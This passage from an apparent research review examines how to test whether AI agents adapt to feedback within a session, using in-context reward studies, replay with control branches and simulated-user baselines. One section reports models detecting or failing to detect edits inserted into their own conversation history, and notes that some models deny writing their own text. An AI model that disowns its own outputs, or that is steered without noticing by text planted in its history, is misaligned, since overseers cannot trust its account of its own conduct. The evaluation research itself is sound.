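A model may also detect that someone has changed the record. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by editing a model's own replies. They found questions on which the model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games. They then inserted reasoning or an answer in favour of the other option, let the model continue, and asked it whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

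Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on their type, and never flagged unaltered text. Detection and behaviour were only loosely related. When the insertion was a complete earlier reply, the model returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases without identifying the reply as foreign. In another 4%, it did identify the reply as foreign but went along with it. An edit can therefore lose its effect even when the model shows no sign of noticing it, possibly because the model's existing preference outweighs one inserted reply.

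Spontaneous remarks are a poor test of whether a model has noticed changes to its history. When Wang and colleagues only asked models to continue altered conversations, the models almost never mentioned the changes. Asking directly is also unreliable because some models deny writing their own text. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing most of its own successful coding sessions as well as those from other models.

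Formatting details can reveal an edit. In one set of recorded sessions, the testing software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own, and removing them changed its answers substantially. Anthropic's models were also more likely to detect an edit when the reasoning had been rewritten in another model's style.

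These experiments concern the model's own replies, so they don't show how often an agent would notice altered comments from a supervisor. They do suggest several precautions. The tester should leave the agent's replies alone where possible and have the same model write any shortened ones. Comparing the raw requests as well as the visible text will reveal stray tags. After collecting the actions, the tester can ask the agent whether the history was edited, using separate copies of both the altered and the unaltered history. This question should not appear in the copies that measure behaviour, because it could change how the agent acts. When Wang and colleagues warned models in advance about possible insertions, the models detected more of them but also raised more false alarms and resisted the insertions more.

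### A change in behaviour is not always an improvement

An agent adapts within a session if the feedback changes what it does, even if its decisions don't become more accurate. Suppose half of the shop's refunds require a receipt, and the agent can't tell which. Whether or not a receipt is required, it asks for one 50% of the time with neutral acknowledgements and 80% of the time with the real comments. The comments raise the rate by 30 points, but the agent is still right half the time, because it now makes the right choice in 80% of the cases that require a receipt and 20% of those that don't. A test that scored only correct decisions would therefore show no effect.

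The same problem affects the results for condensed lessons, because Zhao and colleagues compared success rates. In one of their examples, a customer asked how much they would be refunded for a cancelled order. One stored lesson was not to open an order's details when the total was already visible. The agent cited this lesson in its reasoning, didn't open the order, and gave an answer that was marked as a failure in the evaluation. Without the lessons, it opened the order and answered correctly. The content of the lesson seems to have changed the agent's action for the worse.

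If such failures roughly balance the tasks on which lessons help, the average success rate will barely move when the lessons change, even though the agent is following them. Zhao and colleagues also measured how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output of Qwen3 models, and found that the lessons consistently had little influence. That supports their conclusion that agents largely ignore the lessons, but it doesn't show how often a lesson changed an individual action. A one-step replay could measure this by counting how often the agent opens the order when given the real lesson, an irrelevant lesson or no lesson.

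An agent can also perform better without adapting to feedback, for instance because the history contains useful file paths or because the agent gets another attempt. For each version of the history, the tester should therefore report how often the refund agent asks for a receipt and how often asking was the right decision under the shop's policy.

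## Do language models learn from rewards in their context?

Several research groups have altered or removed the rewards in a model's context, and their conclusions conflict. In some experiments, the model improved much less or not at all without the true rewards. In others, it improved about as much when the rewards were random or missing.

Ordinary reinforcement learning changes a model's weights so that it repeats actions that earned high rewards. In *in-context reinforcement learning*, the weights stay fixed. The model attempts a task, the software adds the attempt and its reward to the context, and the model tries again. Researchers use the term when later attempts are better than earlier ones. Seeing the earlier attempts could cause this improvement even without the rewards, although the name suggests that the rewards cause it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats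 it as established that a model can maximize a numerical reward through in-context reinforcement learning.

### The case for learning from rewards

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24, which requires combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each prompt contained the earlier attempts, a score for every step, and an instruction either to try something different or to aim for a higher reward. GPT-4.1 also assigned the scores, based on whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. Within 50 attempts, it solved 90% of the problems at least once, compared with 49% for independent attempts.

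When Song and colleagues set every reward to zero, performance dropped. But in this game a zero means that the remaining numbers cannot make 24, so the model saw its good steps wrongly marked as failures. That could hurt performance more than showing no scores at all.

In another test, GPT-4.1 mini had to reconstruct the abstracts of 30 papers published after its training data ended. It saw only each paper's title and a reward, the share of the real abstract's wording that its attempt had recovered. This share reached 0.59 after 200 attempts, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44. The model can't have remembered these abstracts, so the improvement is harder to explain by prior knowledge. However, the test had no version with random rewards, and a longer abstract can recover more of the wording without being more accurate.

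Song and colleagues also tested whether attention in Qwen3-32B varies with reward. They randomly labelled earlier attempts with a reward of 1 or 10 and measured how much each of 2,048 attention heads, the components that select which text to draw on, attended to each attempt. The attention of 597 heads varied with the label, compared with about 102 expected by chance. This shows that the model processes the numbers, but not how much they change its next answer.

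### The 2024 bandit study

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) provided earlier evidence from *bandit* problems, in which each attempt consists of a single choice followed by a reward. The models sorted customers' queries and other questions into as many as 150 categories, and after each answer they received a message stating whether it was right. Every attempt involved a new query, unlike in the Game of 24.

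The most successful methods kept only the correct answers in the context. To test the role of the verdicts, Monea and colleagues also removed them, reversed them, and included the wrong answers. The table shows the final accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of queries when each earlier answer had a 10% chance of appearing in the prompt.

| Earlier answers in the context | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
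| None (starting accuracy) | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Right and wrong, no verdicts | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| Right and wrong, reversed verdicts | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Right and wrong, true verdicts | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| Right only, true verdicts | 66.0% | 81.4% |

The paper concludes that models learn only when a reward signal is present, and it calls the gains with missing or reversed verdicts negligible. In this table, however, those gains are 11 to 20 points. True verdicts add another 13 to 19 points, so they mattered, though the models learned somewhat without them. When the software instead put every earlier answer in the prompt, up to the context limit, accuracy without verdicts fell to 3.4% and 5.6%.

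The last row of the table doesn't show that the model read the verdicts. The software used those verdicts to choose the examples, and a model that copied correct examples would have improved even if it ignored the words "correct answer".

The same problem affects a harder version, in which meaningless labels replaced the category names. Keeping only correct answers raised Llama's accuracy on CLINC150 from 0.8% to 27.6%, while accuracy did not improve without rewards. But the software needs rewards to select the correct answers, so removing the rewards took away both the verdicts and the selection.

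### Accumulating and fixed memory

In all these experiments, each attempt becomes part of the context for the next one. A false reward can therefore change the second attempt, which then becomes part of the context for the third. After a few rounds, the versions differ in their attempts as well as their rewards.

In *PARL* (Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger, 2025), GPT-4o played 100 rounds of Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid of ice without falling into a hole, with all earlier rounds in its prompt. In the final test, it reached the goal in 66% of games after true rewards and in none after random rewards. But it had never reached the goal during the 100 rounds with random rewards, so its prompt contained no successful route. A model that ignored the rewards and repeated familiar routes could therefore have produced the same difference.

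The model also did better in blackjack with true rewards, averaging 0.20 per game compared with −0.12 with random rewards. In a third game, about driving a taxi, it did best with no history.

With a fixed memory, the tester collects the attempts first and uses the same ones in every version, changing only the rewards. This one-step replay measures the direct effect of the rewards, while an accumulating memory measures their total effect. A small direct effect could grow over many rounds, so the two experiments can produce different results without contradicting each other.

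### True, flipped, random and missing rewards

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of experiment in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (listed online under a different title, which begins *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*). They studied only what they call direct in-context reinforcement learning, in which the model sees its raw attempts and rewards without any summary or reflection.

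In the accumulating experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B wrote programs for two sets of coding problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and carried out tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The reward for a program was the share of tests it passed. The experiment used 40 tasks from each source, with 50 attempts per coding task and 10 per ScienceWorld task. Once a coding task had more than ten attempts in memory, each prompt showed ten of them at random.

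Four versions differed in the reward attached to each attempt. It was either the true reward, a random value drawn from the observed rewards, nothing, or a flipped value:

*r*_flipped = *r*_max − *r* + *r*_min

Here *r* is the true reward, and *r*_max and *r*_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With flipped rewards, a program that passed 90% of its tests would appear to have passed 10%. If the model learned from rewards, flipping them should have steered it towards its worst programs. Yet with true, flipped, random or missing rewards, the model did clearly better than in independent attempts without memory. On the coding problems, it did slightly worse with flipped rewards than with true ones, and about as well with random or missing rewards as with true ones.

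The table gives the differences in final score with 95% intervals. Coding scores run from 0 to 1, while the final ScienceWorld scores spanned about 80 points.

| Tasks | True minus random | True minus missing |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | +0.005 (−0.064 to +0.075) | +0.037 (−0.056 to +0.130) |
| MBPP+ | +0.028 (−0.042 to +0.098) | +0.014 (−0.064 to +0.091) |
| ScienceWorld | −0.76 (−9.40 to +7.86) | +1.96 (−6.73 to +10.64) |

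Kwon and colleagues call these results indistinguishable but do not claim to have proved that rewards have no effect. They add that even the upper ends of the intervals are a small fraction of the gain from memory. That seems too strong for HumanEval+, where the upper end is 0.13. For 0.13 to be a fifth of the gain, memory would have to raise the score by 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also don't report a test comparing true with flipped rewards, the comparison most likely to reveal an effect.

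### What 14 out of 360 means

The fixed-memory experiment covered six models and 30 problems from each of the two coding sets, for a total of 360 task-model pairs. For each problem, the model first made five independent attempts, which then served as the memory in every version. Kwon and colleagues took five new samples per version, repeated this with three random seeds, and averaged the results. They then sorted the pairs into three groups:

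| Group | Rule | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | True rewards did not beat having no memory | 213 (59.2%) |
| Reward-agnostic | True rewards beat having no memory, but not both random and flipped rewards | 133 (36.9%) |
| Reward-sensitive | True rewards beat all three | 14 (3.9%) |

The count of 14 pairs is too low to be explained by rewards hardly ever mattering. If rewards had no effect and no scores were tied, true, random and flipped rewards would be equally likely to come first, so true rewards would win in at least a third of the 147 pairs that improved, or 49. Either true rewards did worse than false ones or, more plausibly, many scores were tied, which the rule counts as reward-agnostic.

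Ties are common when a problem is easy. Suppose each of the 15 samples either passes or fails. If the model passes half the time whatever the rewards, true rewards will score strictly higher than both false versions in about 27% of cases. If it passes 99% of the time, this happens in only 2%. At that pass rate, even a model that learns from its rewards has almost no room to improve, so the rule would usually label it reward-agnostic.

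With such small samples, the rule also misses real effects. If true rewards raised the chance of passing from 50% to 70%, the rule would classify the pair as reward-sensitive at most 73% of the time with 15 samples and at most 48% with five.

The largest group, "no improvement", has a different problem, because it can include pairs in which the model responds to the rewards. If the model passes half the time both without memory and with true rewards, but only 20% of the time with flipped rewards, it is clearly responding to them, yet the pair would be classified as no improvement under the rule. Reporting the average difference in pass rate between true and flipped rewards over all 360 pairs, with a confidence interval, would avoid these problems.

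### Comparing the reward with the attempt itself

Kwon and colleagues also measured how much an attempt in the memory makes the model likely to produce it again. For an attempt τ at a task *q*, stored in a memory *M*, their *leave-one-out* measure is

Δ(τ) = log π(τ | *q*, *M*) − log π(τ | *q*, *M* without τ)

averaged over the tokens of the attempt. They calculated it for the worst and the best of ten attempts, again with Qwen-3.5-9B.

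| Rewards in the memory | Worst attempt | Best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.416 | 0.162 |
| All true | 0.360 | 0.173 |
| This attempt's flipped, the rest true | 0.474 | 0.145 |

Without any rewards, including the worst attempt in the context multiplied the probability of each of its tokens by about 1.5 on average. As expected, a true low reward made the worst attempt less likely, and a false high reward made it more likely. Rewards shifted the measure by at most 0.058, which is 14% of the 0.416 measured without them. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model responds to the reward but mainly imitates the attempt.

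The 14% depends on the choice of comparison. The version without rewards also lacks them on the other nine attempts, so the second term of the formula changes as well. That term is the same for true and flipped rewards, because the memory without τ is identical. Subtracting one from the other therefore isolates the effect of this attempt's reward:

Δ_flipped − Δ_true = 0.474 − 0.360 = 0.114

This is 27% of 0.416, about twice the published share of 14%. For the best attempt, the difference is 0.028, or 17% of 0.162. The attempt still has a larger effect than its reward, but by less than one would infer from the published share.

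The results for the model's actual output are mixed. Without memory, 16.3% of its programs matched one of the ten attempts, compared with 34.3% when the attempts were in its memory. With every reward set to zero, the figure was still about 27%, so uniformly bad scores didn't stop the copying. Moving the best attempt to the end of the memory raised the rate at which the model copied it from 3.0% to 13.2%, a far larger increase than any reward produced.

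Showing the best attempt without a reward, however, raised the copying rate only from 1.1% to 1.8%. Adding true rewards raised it to 3.0%, so on this measure the reward added more than the attempt. The paper gives no intervals for these rates, and some of them differ between its main text and appendix, so small differences deserve little weight.

Kwon and colleagues also damaged the attempts in the memory. On MBPP+, the average score was 0.245 with intact attempts, 0.243 with their lines reordered and 0.242 with a stray token that broke the program. With attempts at a different problem, it was 0.122. They conclude that the model needs relevant attempts but not correct ones. However, a reordered program still contains most of its original ideas. The comparison also has no version without memory, so it doesn't show how much the intact attempts helped.

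### What could explain the disagreement

| Study | Task | Form of the reward | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monea and colleagues | Sorting queries | "Correct" or "wrong" in words | Accuracy 13 to 19 points higher with true verdicts than with missing or reversed ones |
| Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger | Simple games | Number after each action | Random rewards removed the gain in two of three games |
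| Song and colleagues | Puzzles, writing, science tasks | Numbers, often for each step | Performance fell when all rewards were zero |
| Kwon and colleagues | Programs, science tasks | One number per attempt | Random or missing rewards made little difference |

Model size can't fully explain the differing results. Monea and colleagues found that verdicts had a large effect on Llama 3.1 8B, but Kwon and colleagues included the same model and found two reward-sensitive pairs out of 60. In a repeat of the ScienceWorld experiment with this model, true, flipped and random rewards gave similar results.

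Removing the reward takes away little information when the model can work out for itself that it has failed. A model can often tell that a program is wrong by reading it, and ScienceWorld's replies show when an action has failed. In the sorting task, however, a model may not know which of several similar categories the bank uses until the reward shows whether its answer was right.

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) had models choose repeatedly among three options named with random strings, so only the rewards were useful. Choosing at random would result in half the maximum possible loss. Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost 15% to 16% of the maximum, about the same as a standard bandit algorithm, so they must have used the rewards. OLMo-3.1-32B did worse, losing 29% to 47%.

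Prior knowledge could override this ability. When the worst option was named "Highest", Qwen3-32B lost 71% to 90% of the maximum. OLMo lost all of it in one scenario because it chose the worst option every time, so its context never showed that the others gave higher rewards. Austin and colleagues also found that models explored much more after negative rewards than after positive ones. A score of 0 for a failed program may therefore discourage repetition less than a penalty would.

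Kwon and colleagues repeated the ScienceWorld experiment with Qwen-3.5-9B, replacing the numbers with four labels ranging from "failure" to "success". Flipping the labels made performance worse, although flipping the numbers had not. This is the best evidence that the form of the reward matters, because the model and the tasks stayed the same. But on the leave-one-out measure, the labels had no stronger effect than the numbers. A supervisor's comments on refunds are closer to the labels, and they also name the mistake, so a weak response to numerical scores does not imply a weak response to comments.

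Rewards can also be more or less specific. Song and colleagues attached them to individual steps, which shows the model where an attempt went wrong. If a whole program gets a single score, the model has to find the error itself.

An agent's software can use rewards to choose which past attempts the model sees, and this improved performance in studies by Monea and colleagues and by Kwon and colleagues. Kwon and colleagues found that a memory of the highest-scoring programs worked better than one of the lowest-scoring programs. Rewards can therefore help an agent even if its model makes little use of the rewards in its context. In a test of in-session adaptation, the software must select the same attempts in every version.

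*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) compared ways of replacing rewards in recorded series of choices and found that the measured effect depended on whether the replacement covered all earlier rewards, only the reward just before the predicted choice, or only those from a certain trial onward. According to the paper, the effect of replacing one reward shouldn't be treated as the effect of replacing all of them. Kwon and colleagues' 14% comes from flipping one reward in ten, so it can't by itself show how much the model depends on its whole reward history.

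Kwon and colleagues tested models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and small commercial ones, and state that models above 100 billion remain untested. Individual cases in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) suggest that models differ in how they use feedback. In a game about serving banquets, GPT-5 Mini kept choosing the dish in the same menu position even though guests had rejected some of those dishes. Kimi K3 compared the accepted dishes and worked out that sourness didn't matter. *Learn2Play Bench* presents these runs as illustrations, not as typical behaviour.

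A larger model doesn't always benefit from rewards either. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), GPT-6-Astra worked through 20 scenes of each of eight physical tasks, keeping condensed notes between scenes instead of rereading its raw attempts. Withholding the official result of each scene lowered its success rate on four tasks, raised it on three and left it unchanged on one. Because the agent relied on notes and could also observe its own progress, this result concerns a different kind of memory from Kwon and colleagues' experiments.

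### An experiment that could decide

The most likely explanation is that models use rewards when the task requires them and otherwise mostly imitate. Testing this requires a fixed memory and a task in which the experimenter can control how much information the reward adds.

Monea and colleagues' sorting task would work well. The tester could collect one set of earlier answers, half of them right, and show the same set in every version, with verdicts that are true, shuffled among the answers, reversed or missing. The tester would run each version with ordinary category names and with meaningless ones, and with verdicts in words and as numbers. The models should include Llama 3.1 8B, which both studies used, and at least one much larger model.

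With meaningless names, the model needs the verdict to know whether an earlier answer was right. If true verdicts still do no better than shuffled ones, the model isn't learning from rewards even when it needs them, which would support Kwon and colleagues. If true verdicts help with meaningless names but not with ordinary ones, the rewards in their experiments were probably redundant. If true verdicts help only when written in words, that would suggest the format of the rewards mattered instead.

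A second comparison would show the model only the correct answers, once with the verdicts and once without. Equal accuracy would mean that the large gains from this method in 2024 came from the software's selection of correct answers. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points near 50% accuracy takes about 1,600 answers per version. Monea and colleagues used 500 test queries for each task, which would be too few unless the tester compared the two versions query by query or sampled each query several times.

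## Rerunning the rest of the session

One-step replay stops at the agent's next action, so it can't show what that action leads to. With neutral acknowledgements in its context, the refund agent may pay the laptop customer at request 15 instead of asking for a receipt. In the recorded session, the agent asked, the customer sent a receipt, and the agent then paid. Those later messages don't fit a session where the customer already has the $900. To learn what the agent would do at requests 16 to 20, the tester has to let the session continue from the changed action.

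He and colleagues point out that the new action's result has to come from actually executing the action. Keeping the recorded steps and writing in a plausible result would take less work, but an invented result changes what the agent observes as well as what it did, so the test measures a different effect.

### Two branches from one point

A continued replay of request 15 works as follows:

1. Restore request 15 twice, including the order system, and check both copies against the log.
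2. Replace the supervisor's comments with neutral acknowledgements in one copy. Leave the other copy, the *control branch*, unaltered.
3. Let the same model continue in both. Each branch executes its actions in its own copy of the shop, and customers answer what the agent actually wrote.
4. Have the supervisor respond to the new replies by a rule fixed in advance.
5. Stop after request 20 and score the outcome, such as the money paid without a receipt.
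6. Repeat with new copies and subtract one average from the other.

The rule in step 4 affects what the test measures. If the supervisor stays neutral in both branches, the difference measures how long the old comments continue to have an effect. If the supervisor resumes complaining in both, the altered branch soon contains complaints again, and the difference measures what the old comments add to the effect of the new ones. If the supervisor resumes complaining only in the control branch, the difference combines the effects of the earlier and later comments. In all three cases the first fourteen replies stay as recorded, so measuring the total effect still requires a rerun from request 1.

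The control branch is needed because two continuations of the same history can differ by chance, and because the agent makes every later decision again in a rerun. Shah resamples the action at one step, runs the agent forward and compares the results with the recorded outcome. An early step that doesn't matter can then appear to have an effect, because the agent also remakes the decisive later choice.

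In the four-step chain that Mahale constructed, the first step has no influence on the outcome and the second, a retrieval, largely decides it. When the recorded outcome is 1, redrawing either step and those after it lowers the average outcome to 0.50, so both steps appear to have an effect of −0.50. A control branch corrects this by keeping the recorded action at that step and redrawing only the later steps. Its average outcome is 0.50 for the first step and 0.95 for the second, which gives effects of 0 and −0.45.

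Shah's own remedy is to pick the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero. In 60 runs of the chain, Mahale found that this rule always picked the final tool call. A rule that picks the step with the largest effect, with the later random draws kept as recorded, picked the retrieval in 52 of those runs. The rules differed because the difference came from the retrieval but the outcome wasn't settled until the tool call. A tester who wants to know which of fourteen complaints changed the agent's behaviour would likewise have to decide whether to look for the complaint that the change came from or the one at which the outcome was settled.

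### What happened when the model changed

*The Replay Gap* used two branches to study *routing*, in which software switches an agent to a cheaper or stronger model partway through a task. The experiment consisted of about 900 runs of coding agents on real bug reports. At each fork, one branch switched to the other model and the control branch kept the same one.

Since 99.99% of the return codes from the 11,702 replayed actions matched the originals, restoration errors are an unlikely cause of the differences between branches.

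The table gives the edit distance between each branch's commands and the recorded ones. A recorded state counts as still valid if every command since the fork has matched the recording.

| Switch and starting point | Control | After the switch | Paired difference (95% interval) | Recorded states still valid after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 14 billion parameters, 30% of the way through | 0.67 | 0.94 | +0.27 (0.19 to 0.35) | 3% |
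| 4 to 14 billion parameters, 70% of the way through | 0.49 | 0.75 | +0.25 (0.19 to 0.32) | 34% |
| 14 to 4 billion parameters, 30% of the way through | 0.23 | 0.90 | +0.66 (0.58 to 0.74) | 8% |
| 14 to 4 billion parameters, 70% of the way through | 0.16 | 0.61 | +0.45 (0.37 to 0.53) | 39% |

After the early switches, about three quarters of the branches diverged from the recording at the first command. In five branches, all of which followed a switch, the agent's success or failure at fixing the bug also changed. This happened in none of the 359 control branches, but the five came from only three bug reports.

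The paper then tested whether logs could have predicted these results. For each switch, it assumed that the switched run would end the same way as the new model's separate run on the same bug report. These predictions were right in 97% to 100% of cases, but only because nearly every run failed. They missed all three successes and wrongly predicted success in two other cases. Always predicting failure would have produced three errors instead of five. The predicted code changes also had little in common with the real ones, with an average similarity of at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

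These experiments changed the model, not the feedback, so they are not evidence that agents adapt to feedback. Replacing fourteen comments would probably disturb a session less than replacing the model. The results support the method because they show that software can rebuild an environment accurately and that recorded steps can stop applying very quickly. Even a moderate effect adds up over several requests. If the altered branch makes the same choice as its control 70% of the time at each request, only 17% of branches will still match after five requests.

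### Deleting one document from a search

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) changed an agent's history while keeping its model the same. The 7-billion-parameter agent answered each question by searching Wikipedia up to four times. For each document the agent had read, they deleted that one document from the search results, kept everything earlier as recorded, and reran the rest of the session. A sample of 1,000 questions yielded 23,322 comparisons between the original and rerun sessions.

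In one example, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search returned a passage that named Linda Lingle but not her party. The agent used her name in its next search and found the party. One-step replay could show that deleting the passage changes the next search, but the tester has to continue the run to see how the deletion affects the answer.

The paper gave each document two scores. The first measured how much a model's answer improved when the model saw only that document. The second combined the effects of deleting the document on the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026. About 35.7% of the documents were "bridge" documents, which seemed useful in the run but didn't help on their own.

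That percentage is hard to interpret. Only 3.3% of documents helped a model that saw nothing else, so almost any document that seemed useful in the run would count as a bridge. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate that the percentage would have been 35.6% if the two scores were completely unrelated.

They also compared each rerun with the original run and don't report rerunning any session unaltered. They set the temperature to zero, which doesn't remove all variation. The median effect of a deletion was zero on all three measures, and the answers were on average 0.02 better without the document, on a scale from 0 to 1. If chance caused many of the differences, some documents would seem useful by luck, and the correlation between the two scores would be weaker. With control branches, they could have measured how often chance alone caused a difference.

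Other data from the runs suggest how such documents could help. Names that distinguished relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. This comparison is observational, because nobody removed the names to see whether the next search changed.

The experiment is a history ablation but not a test of feedback, because a Wikipedia passage supplies facts and does not evaluate the agent. The deletion also applied to only one search, so a later search could return the same passage. Deleted feedback can also return if the supervisor repeats a complaint after the fork.

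### Choosing which decisions to replay

Continuing from every request in every session may take too much compute. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) show how to replay only some decisions and still estimate the average over all of them. At a saved decision point, they restore the agent's tools, run both the action it chose and an alternative, and let the same model finish each branch. The difference between the final scores, *D*, measures how much better or worse the chosen action was.

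Before any replay, a predictor trained on earlier data guesses this difference. The software then replays the decision with a known probability *q*, which is never below 0.05, and calculates

estimate = *d* + (*S*/*q*)(*D* − *d*)

Here *d* is the prediction, and *S* is 1 if the software replayed the decision and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the prediction, plus the prediction error divided by *q* if the decision was replayed. If *q* is 0.2, there is a one-in-five chance that the software adds five times the error, so the corrections are right on average even when the predictions are poor. The software must finalize its predictions before it has access to the replay results, and it must record the replay probabilities it actually used.

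In an invented example, a tester has 1,000 decision points. At 250 of them the request is for a large refund, and the comments change the rate of asking for a receipt by 0.40. At the other 750 the refund is small and the change is 0.04, so the average change is 0.13. The tester replays half of the large refunds and a tenth of the small ones, 200 in total. The plain average of these replays is 0.265, about twice the true figure. Counting each replayed large refund twice and each small one ten times corrects the average to 0.13.

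To set the probabilities, Meng and colleagues use

*q* = √(*w* / (η*c*))

and limit the result to between 0.05 and 1. Here *c* is the cost of the replay, and η is a constant chosen to meet the budget. The weight *w* is larger when the prediction is less certain and when the decision matters more for training. Quadrupling *w* doubles the chance of a replay.

They checked the estimates in an artificial environment small enough that they could calculate the true value of each of 2,000 decisions. The predictor's typical error was 0.116, and the corrections reduced it to 0.067. Replaying every decision with equal probability did slightly better, at 0.065. The unequal probabilities helped with training the agent, which was the paper's purpose, by reducing the squared error of the training signal by 7%. A tester who only wants an average effect may lose little by using equal probabilities. Equal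 probabilities also avoid the very large corrections that occur when *q* is small. At *q* = 0.05, the software multiplies the prediction error by 20.

Meng and colleagues also checked 39,936 restorations and found no mismatches in the fields they compared. Their agents searched a fixed local collection of documents, which is easier to restore than a live service. The replays changed the agent's action, not the feedback.

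### Simulating users with nothing to learn

Rerunning whole sessions from request 1 measures the total effect of the comments. It can also show whether the apparent learning in a recorded session could have arisen even with nothing to learn.

In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) developed such a test for HeartSteps, a trial of a phone app for people with high blood pressure. Five times a day, an algorithm decided whether to send the user a suggestion to be active. Its reward was based on the number of steps the user took in the next 30 minutes. Each night it updated its estimate of how much suggestions helped that user, and it sent them more often when the estimated benefit was higher. Unlike a language model, the algorithm stores explicit numerical estimates, but apparent learning can be due to chance in both.

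The test has four steps.

The main score is the share of days on which the algorithm predicted that a suggestion would help. Ghosh and colleagues counted a user as apparently personalized if the score was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, meaning the algorithm almost always favoured the same choice.

**Simulate users for whom suggestions make no difference.** They fitted this model to each user's data:

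*R*ₜ = *g*(*S*ₜ)·α + *A*ₜ *f*(*S*ₜ)·β + εₜ

*R*ₜ is the reward, *S*ₜ describes the user's situation, and *A*ₜ is 1 if the app sent a suggestion and 0 otherwise. The functions *g* and *f* select the relevant features of the situation. The first term predicts the reward without a suggestion, the second is the benefit of sending one, and εₜ is the remaining error. Setting β to zero removes the benefit. The researchers kept the errors in their original order to preserve changes over time that the model didn't capture.

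The researchers reran the algorithm 500 times for each user. Each time, it started from its original settings, chose new actions and learned from the simulated rewards.

**Compare the scores.** If many simulated trials contain as many apparently personalized users as the real trial, chance could explain the real result.

Other scores measured whether the forecasts consistently depended on a particular feature, such as the user's location. For these scores, the simulation removed only that feature's influence on the benefit.

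### The HeartSteps results

Of the trial's 91 users, 63 had enough reliable data for the main score, and fewer had enough for the scores about particular features.

| Apparent pattern | Users in the real trial | Simulated trials with at least as many |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 | 18 of 63 | About 20% |
| Score of at least 0.9 | 17 of 63 | None |
| Score of at most 0.1 | 1 of 63 | All |
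| Forecast depended on how variable the user's activity was | 39 of 60 | None |
| Forecast depended on location | 7 of 12 | None |
| Forecast depended on engagement with the app | 4 of 43 | Most or all |

Chance could easily explain the total of 18 extreme scores in the real trial, but not the fact that 17 of them were high, since extreme scores in the simulations were often low. The simulated scores were probably low because the algorithm subtracts an allowance for the burden of frequent messages, so it tends to forecast no benefit for users whom suggestions don't help. Comparing the real scores with the simulations accounts for this tendency, whereas simply comparing them with 0.5 would not.

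Ghosh and colleagues split the scores by direction to refine the first result, and they describe the whole analysis as exploratory. The finding for all 18 users depended on the exact cut-offs, but the separate findings for high and low scores did not. When they compared each of the 18 users with simulations of the same user, 13 had scores that the simulations rarely or never matched.

The trial's designers had expected engagement to help the algorithm decide when to send suggestions, but the test showed no sign that it did. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) used a similar test on messages about dental care. It found evidence of real learning in some situations, but in another the apparent learning was probably due to chance.

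### What a wrong simulator would do

The simulated users in HeartSteps were simplified. In the model, the benefit of a suggestion in a given situation stayed constant throughout the trial. The simulations also kept most of each user's circumstances as recorded, even though the suggestions could have affected nearly all of them except the temperature.

If real users' behaviour fluctuates in ways that the simulator misses, chance patterns may be stronger in the real trial than in the simulated ones, and they will look like learning. Keeping the model's errors in their original order reduces this risk but does not remove it. A simulator that is too erratic can hide real learning. An extreme result is evidence only against the simulator as a whole. No simulated trial had 17 high scores, but in principle an error elsewhere in the model could have caused this, even if suggestions had no benefit.

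The tester can check whether the conclusion changes across several plausible simulators. The tester can also simulate users who do benefit, to find out how often the test detects real learning.

For the refund agent, a supervisor who writes only "Good" or "Not good enough", at random, is the equivalent of a user with nothing to learn. Suppose the agent in the recorded session asked for a receipt on one of the first five requests and four of the last five, a rise of 60 percentage points. The tester reruns the session 500 times with random verdicts, and 90 reruns (18%) show a rise at least as large. The recorded session would then be weak evidence of adaptation, because chance and the order of the requests would often produce such a rise.

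### Cost, irreversible actions and simulated people

With 36 samples of each version, a one-step replay of request 15 takes 72 model calls. Continuing through request 20 takes at least 432 calls, and rerunning all twenty requests takes at least 1,440. Simulating customers and supervisors adds more calls.

In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used forks to train a 14-billion-parameter coding agent. Forking each training run at up to four points raised computing time from 188 to 321 GPU-hours. They used only tasks that passed a consistency check based on three reruns. A tester who applies the same filter gets cleaner results, but those results may not hold for tasks with less predictable tools.

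Irreversible actions are harder to handle. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and exclude real ones with side effects, and Meng and colleagues say live services need isolation or an accurate emulator. A tester can build a simulated order system fairly easily because its rules are known, and can code the supervisor's commenting rule.

Customers are harder to simulate. Once the agent writes something new, the recorded customer's next message may no longer answer it, so another language model usually has to play the customer. If this simulated customer sends a receipt whenever the agent asks, while real customers often complain or leave, the agent will see asking succeed too often and may ask more in both branches. Subtracting the control removes this bias only if it is equally large in both. The tester can check the simulated customers by running them on the recorded conversations and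 comparing their replies with the real ones. Reporting the one-step result separately also helps, because no simulated reply has influenced it.

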